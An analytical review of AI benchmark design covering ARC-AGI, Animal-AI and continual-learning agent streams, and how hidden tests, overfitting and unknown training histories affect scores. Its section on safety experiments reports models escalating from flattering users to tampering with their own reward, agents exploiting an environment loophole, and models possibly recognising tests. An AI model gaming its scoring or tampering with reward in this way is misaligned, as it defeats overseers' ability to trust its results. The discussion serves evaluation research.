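The agents had clearly learned something, since the best one solved nearly a third of the detour tasks and the rule solved none. But in three types of task, the average agent did worse than the rule. *Articulated Animal AI*, a 2024 paper on a successor environment, calls the results disappointing and reports that even the best agents did much worse than a human child on everything except food retrieval, internal models and numerosity.

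The top two entrants, Trrrrr and Ironbar, were also the least specialised for their level of performance. Crosby and colleagues measured specialisation by how much an agent's scores varied between types of task. An agent that scores 100% on half the types and 0% on the rest has the same average as one that scores 50% on all of them, but its scores vary much more.

### What the self-made curricula left out

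In the gravity tasks, where food may start high up, many agents failed to recognise food in the top half of their view. Crosby and colleagues think this is because the agents had trained mostly with food on the ground. Contestants could have put food on ledges in their training arenas, but they hadn't thought of it or hadn't done it often enough, and the agents learned that food is always low down. Testing such an agent on more arenas like the ones it trained in would not have revealed the problem.

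The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, tried to catch gaps like this one by repeatedly training an agent in arenas he had designed with some randomised features, watching how it behaved on a separate set of tests he had made, and then changing the training arenas, the algorithm or the rewards. For example, he added a small reward for moving upwards, which made the agent seek out ramps. This helped in some of the hidden tasks, but the idea that ramps matter came from him.

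Makoviichuk based both his tests and his training arenas on his own idea of the task distribution, so the tests could reveal only the weaknesses he thought to test for. Still, he won, which suggests that looking for failures and revising the curriculum is worth the effort.

The contest can't show how much of the poor performance came from the curricula. Perhaps the learning algorithms would have failed at tool use whatever they had practised. Since the organisers have now published all 900 problems, a researcher could find out by training the same algorithm on half of the tool-use tasks and testing it on the other half. (The split should be between tasks, because the three versions of each task are so similar.)

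Publication also meant that the tests were no longer secret. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), the paper that introduced the arena, had warned that after the contest it would be even more important for researchers to disclose how they trained their agents, because otherwise nobody could tell whether an agent could find food robustly or had just practised on the published tests. Crosby and colleagues said they were adding new hidden tasks. Voudouris (2023) describes a later version with buttons and food dispensers, and tests several agents, including the reinforcement learning system DreamerV3.

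### Chollet's measure of intelligence

The ARC puzzles come from Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. By a curriculum, Chollet means everything that passes between a system and a single task during training: the situations, the system's responses and the feedback. For one task, leaving aside a weight for how much the task matters, the formula is

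θ × Σ p(C) × G(C) / (B + E(C)),

where

- θ is the level of skill the system must reach
- p(C) is the probability of curriculum C
- G(C) is how much the system had to generalise
- B is the relevant knowledge it started with
- E(C) is the relevant information it received in training.

The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill. If the system reaches that skill after only one in ten equally likely curricula, only that tenth counts towards its score. The complete measure averages this result over all the tasks in its scope.

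Chollet defines G, B and E through the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task has 1,000 bits. System A starts with 600 of them built in and can take another 200 from its training data, so it has to supply the other 200 itself. B is then 0.6, E is 0.2 and G is 0.2, and the fraction is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. System B starts with only 100 bits and also gets 200 from training, so its fraction is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If both reach the same skill, system B scores about nine times as high. A system that starts with the whole solution gets zero. (This assumes that the three parts don't overlap. Real cases would be messier.)

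The formula discounts built-in knowledge because the designer, not the system, supplied it. It also discounts experience because a system that needs a million examples to reach a level of skill learns less from each one than a system that needs ten.

Nobody can calculate this measure for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the length of the shortest program, and the calculation also requires a list of the possible curricula and their probabilities. Chollet's puzzles therefore control the same quantities more crudely, by giving few examples, requiring only knowledge that nearly everyone has, and including hidden tasks that designers can't prepare for individually.

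### The puzzles and their sets

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce the grid that the rule would turn it into. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the only knowledge required is of concepts that young children have, such as objects, simple shapes and small numbers. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so each one is a separate task with a handful of instances.

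| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 for training, 400 for evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 1,000 for training, 120 for evaluation | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

(The figure of 1,000 comes from the research review *ARC-AGI 2025*. Chollet and colleagues list only 400 training puzzles, taken from the first version.)

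The semi-private set exists because commercial AI models run on their owners' computers. To test such a model, an evaluator has to send it the puzzles, and the company could in principle keep them. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that the organisers use separate puzzles for these tests so that nothing leaks from the private set. Contest entries run without internet access, so the organisers can test them on the private puzzles without risking a leak.

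### A hundred puzzles and ten thousand entries

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the contest, has been open about the faults of the first version. The private set contained only 100 puzzles. For an agent that solves about half of all such puzzles, a score on 100 has a standard error of 5 points. The best private score in 2024 was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 65%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because people wrote the puzzles by hand instead of drawing them at random from a distribution.

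The same 100 puzzles had also been in use since 2019. By the end of 2024, ARC Prize estimated that contestants had made about 10,000 submissions against them, and saw some risk of overfitting. Picking the best of many entries inflates the winning score even if nobody tries to exploit the test. If 10,000 entries would each solve 40% of all such puzzles, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 59% on a set of 100. Real entries share ideas and fail on many of the same puzzles, so the effect is smaller. But even with a correlation of 0.9 between errors, the best score would be about 6 points too high.

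Contestants can do more damage by learning from each score. In a hypothetical test of 100 yes-or-no questions, a contestant could submit 400 sheets of random answers, keep the sheets that score above 50, and answer each question as most of those sheets did. The final sheet would get about 88 questions right, although the contestant had never seen a question. Random guessing wouldn't work on ARC's grids, but a contestant with two plausible ways of handling some kind of puzzle can submit both and keep the better one. After enough such choices, the program fits the 100 hidden puzzles better than it fits others. ARC Prize's *3 month update* mentions the risk of probing the set through frequent submissions and reports that the organisers had lowered the daily limit.

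Many of the puzzles could also be solved by brute force, in which a program tries huge numbers of combinations of simple operations, such as rotating or recolouring, until one fits the examples. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles this way, and ARC Prize estimated from that contest's data that brute force could solve more than half of all ARC puzzles. This fault would remain even if the private set were large and had never been used. Such a program does generalise to new puzzles, but Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns.

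Finally, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports evidence that the public evaluation puzzles were easier than the private ones, although the organisers had meant them to be equally hard. It suggests four possible reasons: the sets were small, models had seen the public puzzles, programs had overfitted to them, or the organisers had failed to match the difficulty. Only prior exposure and overfitting are failures of generalisation, so a drop from public to private scores couldn't show how much a program had overfitted. Chance alone could produce a sizeable drop. For an agent that solves half of all puzzles, the difference between its scores on two random sets of 100 has a standard deviation of 7 points.

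### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

In the 2025 contest, the organisers used the semi-private puzzles for the running leaderboard and kept the private ones for the final scores. The 1,455 teams could therefore learn from the scores of their 15,154 entries without overfitting to the final test. This separation was the most important fix. Microsoft used the same split between validation and test material for its text games.

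ARC Prize also tested the new puzzles on more than 400 people and kept only the puzzles that at least two of them had solved. It used the results to even out the difficulty of the different sets, which makes scores on them easier to compare. But two sets that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a program, as GoodAI found with its own tasks. The new puzzles also require more steps of reasoning, and people need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

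The best entry in 2025 scored 24%. It came from a team at NVIDIA that trained its model on many artificial puzzles and then on the examples in each test puzzle. GoodAI had advised its contestants in 2017 to make their own extra tasks, and by 2025 computers could do this on a large scale.

### Can the hidden tasks be too similar?

GoodAI wanted the training and evaluation curricula to come from the same distribution. The success of artificial puzzles led the ARC Prize Foundation to argue in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that hidden tasks should instead come from a different distribution than any public ones.

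The argument is that a developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, the model has practised something close to almost any puzzle the organisers could write, so it no longer needs to adapt much, even if the test puzzles are secret. The foundation believes this has happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by ARC's usual numbering, which was not in the prompt. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC data, but Chollet and colleagues concede they can't say how much that raised its scores.

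Both positions make sense because they concern different abilities. However much a model has practised, its score on fresh puzzles from the same distribution still measures how well it solves ARC puzzles. But after that practice, the score no longer shows how well the model would learn something unfamiliar, which is what Chollet wants to know.

Drawing the hidden tasks from another distribution makes a low score harder to interpret, though. Contestants can't find out what to prepare for, which is partly intentional, and the score is an average over a distribution that only the organisers know.

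### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine what the agent has learned. The agent must finish each level before trying the next, as in GoodAI's contest.

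Each game is therefore a short curriculum, and a set of 55 hidden games is a sample of 55 curricula, whereas GoodAI had one. If an agent's scores vary between games with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 55 games has a standard error of about 4 points.

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a typical person who finished that level. The score is the person's number of actions divided by the agent's, squared, so an agent that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets (10/20)² = 25%. Later levels count for more. Unlike GoodAI's total number of steps, this method prevents one long level from dominating the result.

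The designers tried to make the games different from one another. They checked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar. They also tried each game on ten people and kept it only if at least two finished every level.

The 25 public games are easier than the hidden ones and deliberately don't represent everything in them. To show how little a public score means, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying people's moves. This program is a real example of Agent A, which had stored the answers to its training curriculum. The foundation therefore leaves scores on the public games out of its official ranking.

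It also hired researchers to build a *harness* (the software around a model that feeds it the game and manages its memory) using only three public games, then tested the results on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. But neither game was among the three the researchers used, so the harness did carry over to the first. The example is better evidence that a harness can help enormously with some new games and not at all with others.

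Contestants have had similar trouble predicting their hidden scores. ARC Prize reports that Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who was third at the halfway stage of the 2026 contest, found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results. Murad got his best result with all the extra machinery he had built turned off. The leading team, Tufa Labs, found that hand-made tools made its model perform worse.

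### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best official score on the semi-private games was 0.5%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the next generation of models. In July, OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize ran the test. Its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

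ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses each company's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored up to 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. In one set of runs with those features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

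The next table adds later models, with figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and from the news report by Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Best result with either harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the other harness. The hidden games are the same in both columns, so the gaps of 16 to 48 points come from how the models store what they have learned, not from the unfamiliarity of the games. The very low scores in spring may partly have had a similar cause. GoodAI's contest had the same problem in 2017, when an awkward interface made it hard to tell whether agents were bad at generalising.

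Scoring 100% on unseen games, with no instructions, is strong evidence that a model can learn new games of this kind. Developers may also have trained their models on imitations of the public games. ARC Prize can exclude specially built harnesses from its ranking, but hiding the test games doesn't show what a model was trained on.

Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, but they have improved almost as fast. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody has claimed its grand prize. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

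### How long a hidden test lasts

A hidden set protects against overfitting only while people use it sparingly. The two 2026 contests received 98,208 entries, nearly ten times as many as ARC-AGI-1 received in its first five years. Using a separate set for the final scores limits the harm, and comparing scores on the two sets can show how much the leaderboard overstates the performance of the top entries. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a best score of 75.56% on the running leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. That is 3 points above the score that won the contest, so if Frieder entered that version in the final, it scored at least 3 points lower there. A 3-point drop could easily be chance, given how much scores vary between games.

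Every test of a commercial model also exposes the tasks to the company that owns the model. ARC Prize asks companies to agree not to keep the data, and it replaces the benchmark about once a year. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

This check is hard to interpret when models are improving quickly. A model that solves 60% of the public tasks and 40% of the semi-private ones has a gap of 20 points. A later model that solves 99% and 97% has a gap of only 2 points, even if nothing has leaked, because neither score can exceed 100%. A better check would be to hold back a random sample of the semi-private tasks, then run a new model on both the held-back tasks and the rest. A model that had seen only the rest should do worse on the held-back tasks, and the random split would rule out systematic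 differences in difficulty. But the held-back tasks would be unexposed only the first time they were used, so the organisers would have to keep making more.

Outsiders also can't check what a hidden set contains, so they have to trust the organisers' description of it. ARC's organisers meant their first sets to be equally hard and discovered only years later that they probably weren't. Contestants could find this out only by noticing that their scores fell. By contrast, anyone can inspect a published generator, such as Procgen's, and draw new levels from it.

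Publishing the hidden tasks once a version has retired, as the Animal-AI organisers did, would let outsiders check afterwards whether one set was harder.

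## Language-model agents: task streams and unknown training histories

The organisers of the ARC Prize can hide their test tasks, but they can't find out what a commercial model trained on. Every evaluator of language models has this problem. The training curriculum C₀ starts with text covering much of the internet, followed by many reinforcement learning tasks, most of which the company doesn't disclose. If an evaluator builds the evaluation curriculum C₁ from existing material, no outsider can show that C₀ and C₁ are separate.

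If the model trained on the test tasks themselves, its score on C₁ will probably be too high. Even if it only trained on many similar tasks, as may have happened with the ARC puzzles, a high score is weak evidence that the agent learned anything during the test.

One way round this is to measure how much an agent improves during the test. Two benchmarks published in June 2026 do this with *streams*, the field's usual word for a sequence of tasks, whether or not they get harder. The agent learns by keeping transcripts, notes or files that it can consult in later tasks, while the model itself doesn't change.

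### AgentCL: streams with and without reusable parts

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task stream. In a *compositional* stream, the tasks are chosen so that a solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from one task is useful in a later one. For example, a programming stream might first require a function that tests whether a number is prime, and later one that lists all the primes below 1,000. In a *naive* stream, nothing guarantees that earlier work will help with later tasks.

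They used these streams to compare agent memory designs, including their own, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable ones. The next table shows the percentage of programming tasks solved, as listed in Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*. ReAct appears to be the baseline without memory.

| Memory design | Compositional stream | Naive stream |
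|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| MemProbe | 66.7 | 43.1 |
| ExpRAG | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| ReMem | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| DC-RS | 48.6 | 35.4 |
| LangMem | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| AWM | 39.6 | 44.5 |

No memory design beat the baseline on the naive stream. The designs also differed by only 9 points there, compared with 27 on the compositional stream, and AWM went from last place to first. Shu and colleagues conclude that naive streams are a poor way to tell memory designs apart.

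That is a good reason to use compositional streams for research, but users will want to know which kind of stream their own work resembles. If we take the scores at face value, MemProbe gains 21.9 points on a compositional stream and loses 1.7 on a naive one, so it improves the average score if more than about 7% of streams are compositional. ExpRAG gains 17.7 and loses 5.2, so its threshold is about 23%. The two kinds of stream are draws from different curriculum distributions, and the benchmark can't show how common each kind is in practice.

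Results in other domains are similar. Wizwand's *SOTA Complex Task Solving benchmarks and papers with code* lists best scores of 90% on the compositional stream and 55% on the naive one for deep research, where the agent has to search for evidence. Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* lists scores on simulated science experiments of 64.4% for ReAct and between 58.9% and 66.7% for three memory designs.

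AgentCL also has a held-out test, in which agents that have finished a coding stream attempt problems from another dataset. The best score was 71.7% after the compositional stream and 70.8% after the naive one. So, at least for the best designs, the experience that helped a lot within the compositional stream seems to have made little difference outside it.

An agent's designer may know the held-out problems even though the agent has not stored them. The team that built the streams also built MemProbe, which came first on at least three of them, so testing it on another team's streams would be useful. Wizwand's coding table also gives only one average for each design and kind of stream. Without a measure of how much scores vary between streams and orders, readers can't tell whether the 4-point difference between MemProbe and ExpRAG would hold on a new sample of streams and orders.

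### Continual Learning Bench: unfamiliar databases and five other streams

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, wrote six streams around regularities that an agent should be able to discover only through experience. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer earns

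1 − (queries used)/15.

A wrong answer earns nothing.

The reviews are public, but Asawa and colleagues disguised the database. They abbreviated the column names, stored prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products, and added misleading columns. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. After question 20, the database changes. For example, one table gets a new name, and a new column holds the current prices while the old one remains. An agent that relies too heavily on its old notes will then make mistakes.

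To measure learning, Asawa and colleagues also run each system without its experience, so that it meets every question as if it were the first. The *normalised gain* is

(r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀),

where r₁ is the average reward with experience, r₀ is the average without it, and r_max is the highest average possible. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.55 per question on the database with experience and 0.21 without. It therefore gained about 0.35 out of a possible 0.79, or 44%.

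The highest overall gain, 25.4%, came from a simple system in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the whole conversation in its context. Systems with special memory modules generally did worse. The next table breaks the 25.4% down by stream, using the published totals.

| Stream | Instances | What the agent can learn | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 12 | growth rates for groups of products | 71% |
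| Database questions | 40 | where and how the data are stored | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | which channels exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Software repairs | 19 | how two code repositories are organised | 23% |
| Disease studies | 20 | what predicts survival across studies | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | how each opponent plays | 3% |

Asawa and colleagues give a 95% margin of 3.6 points for the overall gain, based on five runs of each stream. These runs shuffle the instances within each stage where the design allows it, but the stages always come in the same order. The poker agent always meets the opponent who calls every bet first, for example, and the software agent always finishes one repository before starting the other. The margin therefore describes repeated runs of six curricula and leaves out the differences between curricula. If we treat the six streams as a random sample of possible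 streams, the 95% interval for the average gain runs from about 0% to 51%. (The sample isn't random, and six streams are too few to check the shape of the distribution, so this is only a rough guide.)

The ranking of systems is also less certain than it looks. Claude Code, using the same model, had an overall gain of 23.9%. It did better than the simple system on three streams and worse on the other three.

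Asawa and colleagues do not describe any separate streams for development. The benchmark has a public leaderboard, and they invite submissions of new systems. A designer who tries thirty versions of a memory module on these six streams and submits the best will get the same kind of inflated score as the continual-learning researchers who tuned and tested on one task sequence.

### What a no-memory baseline controls for

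In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) argues for a no-memory baseline because a model can score well without learning from experience. Subtracting the baseline score removes the advantage of a generally stronger model and accounts for some instances being easier than others.

The baseline can even remove the effect of remembered answers. Suppose the model saw a share f of the test answers during training and always gets those questions right. On the rest, it averages b without experience and m with it. If the maximum is 1, its two averages are

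r₀ = f + (1 − f)b and r₁ = f + (1 − f)m.

The raw gain is (1 − f)(m − b), so it shrinks as the model memorises more of the answers. The normalised gain is (m − b)/(1 − b), which doesn't depend on f, so a model that has already memorised half the answers gets the same normalised gain as one that has memorised none.

Differences in what the models already knew had even less effect on the baseline in the radio stream. Without experience, every system in the benchmark scored almost exactly 19.8 out of 90, whichever model it used, because an agent that sees only the current scan can't know about channels that are silent at the time.

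The calculation assumes that the model recalls the same answers with and without experience, which may not be true. An agent might need several tasks from a familiar codebase before it recognises the project and remembers how the real maintainers fixed it. The agent never sees more than one task in the no-memory baseline, so the baseline would miss this recall, and the recalled answers would count as learning.

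The software stream is the most exposed to this problem. Its 19 tasks come from two public repositories through SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, so the bugs and their fixes may be in the training data. Prior exposure to the code could also hide learning, because an agent that already knows how the repositories are laid out has less to discover. Repeating the experiment on repositories that have never been public would show which effect is larger.

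When an agent does better with memory than without it, the gain doesn't necessarily come from its task stream, either. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gave an agent working for one user the memory built up for another, whose tasks had very little in common with the first user's. The memory was frozen, so the agent couldn't add anything from its own stream, but its accuracy still improved moderately. Some of what these memories contain must be general advice, which a better prompt might have supplied. To find out what an agent learned from its own stream, an evaluator should compare it with an agent whose memory comes from an unrelated stream.

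It also helps to know at what stage of a task the gain appears. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies agents that carry out a series of machine-learning projects, and separately measures how earlier experience changes their starting point, exploration and final result. An agent that only starts from a better position has learned something less useful than one that also finds better solutions.

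Finally, the baseline has to be accurate. Asawa and colleagues ran it once for each system and stream, because the order of instances can't affect an agent without memory. But scores also vary from run to run. Their error margins for the gain are identical to those for the reward, so they treat the single baseline run as exact.

The disease stream shows how much this can matter. Five systems based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had total scores without experience ranging from 0.38 to 1.38. Differences in how the systems prompt the model may explain some of this range, but chance could explain much of it. The simplest system had a standard error of 0.39 over its five runs with experience, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.88 between single runs. If single baseline runs vary as much, the standard error of the gain is about 0.96 rather than 0.39.

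The system with the lowest score on that stream, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad, also had the largest gain, 0.80. It scored −0.78, which is worse than giving the overall survival rate for every group of patients. Its gain was large because its one baseline run scored −1.58.

### Holding the training history constant

A no-memory baseline also can't show whether a company has trained its model to work through streams. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect of such training can be. They gave agents tasks from two existing benchmarks, either each in a fresh session or one after another in a single session. The benchmarks were GAIA2, which simulates the apps on a user's phone, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of problems in software repositories.

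The experiment used 20 sequences of phone tasks, with up to 20 tasks each, and 11 sequences of software tasks, with up to 40 each. Froger and colleagues calculated margins of error by resampling whole sequences instead of single tasks, which accounts for the dependence between tasks in a sequence. Each sequence had one fixed order, so the experiment didn't test the effect of order.

As in AgentCL's naive streams, nobody had designed these tasks to build on one another, and experience didn't raise the scores much. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about as well in long sessions as in fresh ones. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower on average in long sessions, although its scores on the software tasks in fresh sessions were close to those of the other two models.

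Froger and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, in four ways, each with the same 9,600 phone tasks. The simulated users in these tasks don't appear in the evaluation, and none of the tasks involves software engineering. The table shows the percentage of software tasks the model solved after training.

| Further training | Fresh sessions | One long session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
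| None | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Single tasks, each after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
| Sequences of six tasks | 47.6 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
| Sequences of six tasks after a long history | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

The last kind of training raised the score by 16.4 points in long sessions but by only 2.2 in fresh ones. Someone who received the first and last of these models without knowing how they were trained would see similar baselines and might attribute the gap in long sessions to a fundamental difference in design. Most of the improvement seems to come from practice with long histories, since adding sequences of tasks to that practice raised the score by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error.

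All five models start from Muse Glimmer-30B. Its original training may have included some of the public repositories, but that would be true for all five, so it can't easily explain why one does so much better than another. Researchers who can train the model themselves can therefore study the effect of a particular kind of training without knowing everything that came before it. This doesn't help an outsider who wants to know whether a finished commercial model has already been trained on something like the test.

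### Safety experiments on curricula of exploitable tasks

The distinction between one curriculum and many also matters in research on *specification gaming*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task's designer intended. Some researchers deliberately train a model on a curriculum of tasks whose scoring it can exploit, then check whether the misbehaviour carries over to tasks outside that curriculum. If it does, small flaws in a company's training tasks could have serious consequences elsewhere.

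Denison and colleagues (2024) designed a curriculum of five such tasks, starting with flattery of the user and becoming more difficult and more dishonest. They found that models trained on the earlier tasks sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, reused this curriculum with one task replaced, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as follows:

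1. The model attempts the first task many times.
2. The experimenters keep the attempts that score above a threshold and train the model on them. In these tasks, a high score requires exploiting the scoring.
3. They test the new model on the next task before training it on that task.
4. They repeat this up to the fourth task. The fifth is only for testing.

If fewer than ten attempts at a task pass the threshold, training stops there.

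McKee-Reid and colleagues compared two ways of producing the attempts. In one, the model got a single try. In the other, it saw its reward and could reflect and try again, up to five times. They gave both methods the same budget of generated text and ran the whole curriculum three times with each.

Misbehaviour appeared on the fifth task in two of the three runs with several tries, though very rarely. It never appeared in the three runs with single tries, but two of those stopped early, after training on only two tasks. Even if we count those two as complete runs without misbehaviour, both runs with misbehaviour would fall in the several-tries group 1 time in 5 if the methods were equally likely to lead to it. If we leave out the two runs that stopped, the chance is 1 in 2. McKee-Reid and colleagues write in their abstract only that allowing several tries "may increase" the tendency, which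 is about as much as the evidence supports.

All six runs used the same curriculum, with the tasks in the same order. Apart from the replaced task, the earlier study used this curriculum too. The two studies therefore tested roughly one curriculum, and the repeated runs don't show how the result would vary with other tasks.

One curriculum is enough to show that this kind of carry-over can happen, which may be enough for a safety warning, but it can't show how often it happens. Even if only 5% of all curricula with exploitable scoring had this effect, an experimenter who drew one at random would still see it 1 time in 20, so a single positive result hardly narrows down the share. This curriculum also wasn't drawn at random, because its designers built it to find out whether misbehaviour would escalate.

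Showing that misbehaviour is rare would take even more curricula. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of curricula lead to misbehaviour, an experimenter would have to test 29 randomly chosen curricula, rather than one curriculum 29 times, and see no misbehaviour from any of them.

McKee-Reid and colleagues could have used the same number of training runs to try each method once on three different curricula. They would have had to write more tasks, but would not have needed more computing time. Training on the same tasks in a random order would also have shown whether the gradual escalation matters or whether practice on any of the tasks is enough.

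Another of their experiments involved no training. On the fourth task, GPT-4o mini never misbehaved in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of sessions when it could see its reward and try again. More capable models misbehaved far more often, in up to 97% of sessions. So models can misbehave on that task without a training curriculum, and good behaviour in single attempts is weak evidence of good behaviour in longer sessions.

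Froger and colleagues accidentally found something similar in 2026. In a pilot run that they excluded from their results, a mistake in the test environment left a loophole. Agents in long sessions found it during the early tasks and reached a 100% success rate by the third task. Agents in fresh sessions never used it, because each reset erased what they had discovered. Froger and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman that tests for such exploits in both isolated and sequential tasks.

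These later studies let an agent learn from experience during the test, whereas the 2024 experiments mainly changed the model by training it on a curriculum. They add evidence that misbehaviour can build up over a sequence of tasks, but they don't provide the varied training curricula that are still missing.

The 2024 curriculum has also become harder to reuse. McKee-Reid and colleagues published their prompts in full, so newer models may have been trained on them and on an explanation of what the experiment was designed to detect. A newer model that behaves well on the fifth task might have learned to behave well in general, or it might only have recognised the test.

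### New tasks, generated worlds, private streams and disclosure

A model can't have trained on evaluation tasks written after it was finished, so nobody needs to know its training history. The models tested in Continual Learning Bench came out between December 2025 and April 2026, before the benchmark was published in June, so they are unlikely to have seen its 40 database questions, which an expert wrote by hand. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) also uses newly written tasks, but on a larger scale, with 16,125 marking criteria written by people and 19 simulated applications. Agents have to pass each level to unlock the next, as in GoodAI's contest.

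Writing tasks is expensive, so many benchmarks reuse old ones. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), for example, collects about 30,000 tasks and selects five streams of 100 tasks each. New tasks stay new for only one generation of models, because later models can train on whatever the evaluator publishes. A model that has practised on thousands of disguised databases would probably also find a new one easy.

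Generated worlds are easier to renew. Asawa and colleagues invented a disease and a furniture retailer for two of their streams, so no model can have read the survival rates or sales figures beforehand. In poker, a program deals the cards and plays the opponents' hands. It uses the same random seeds every time, so all systems play the same 120 hands. This makes comparisons fairer, but a designer could fit a system to those hands. New seeds for the final test would prevent this with almost no extra work.

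New seeds wouldn't make the opponents unfamiliar, though. One is a "calling station", a type of player that poker books have described for decades and explained how to beat. The agent only has to recognise which opponent it faces, rather than work out a strategy from scratch. Companies can also train models on the generator, as they can with artificial ARC puzzles.

Private streams keep the exact tasks out of the training data, as long as nobody leaks them. The ARC Prize has shown that organisers can keep tasks private for years, but streams are harder to protect than single puzzles. To test a commercial model on a stream of 40 tasks, the evaluator has to send the model's owner all 40 in order, along with the feedback the agent receives after each one. A company that kept the record would have a complete training curriculum. The evaluator also needs many streams, since each counts as only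 one sample. Outsiders can't check what the streams contain.

The remaining option is for developers to disclose what they trained on, as both Meinert and colleagues and the Animal-AI organisers have asked. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse, and outsiders usually can't check what they disclose. Even with a complete and honest list, people could disagree about which of the millions of training tasks are similar enough to the test to matter.

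Partial disclosure can still be useful. Froger and colleagues report how many tasks they trained on, where the tasks came from and how they differ from the evaluation, which is enough to interpret the effect of their own training. But their starting model had already been trained on tool use and other agent tasks, and they don't report the same details for that earlier training.
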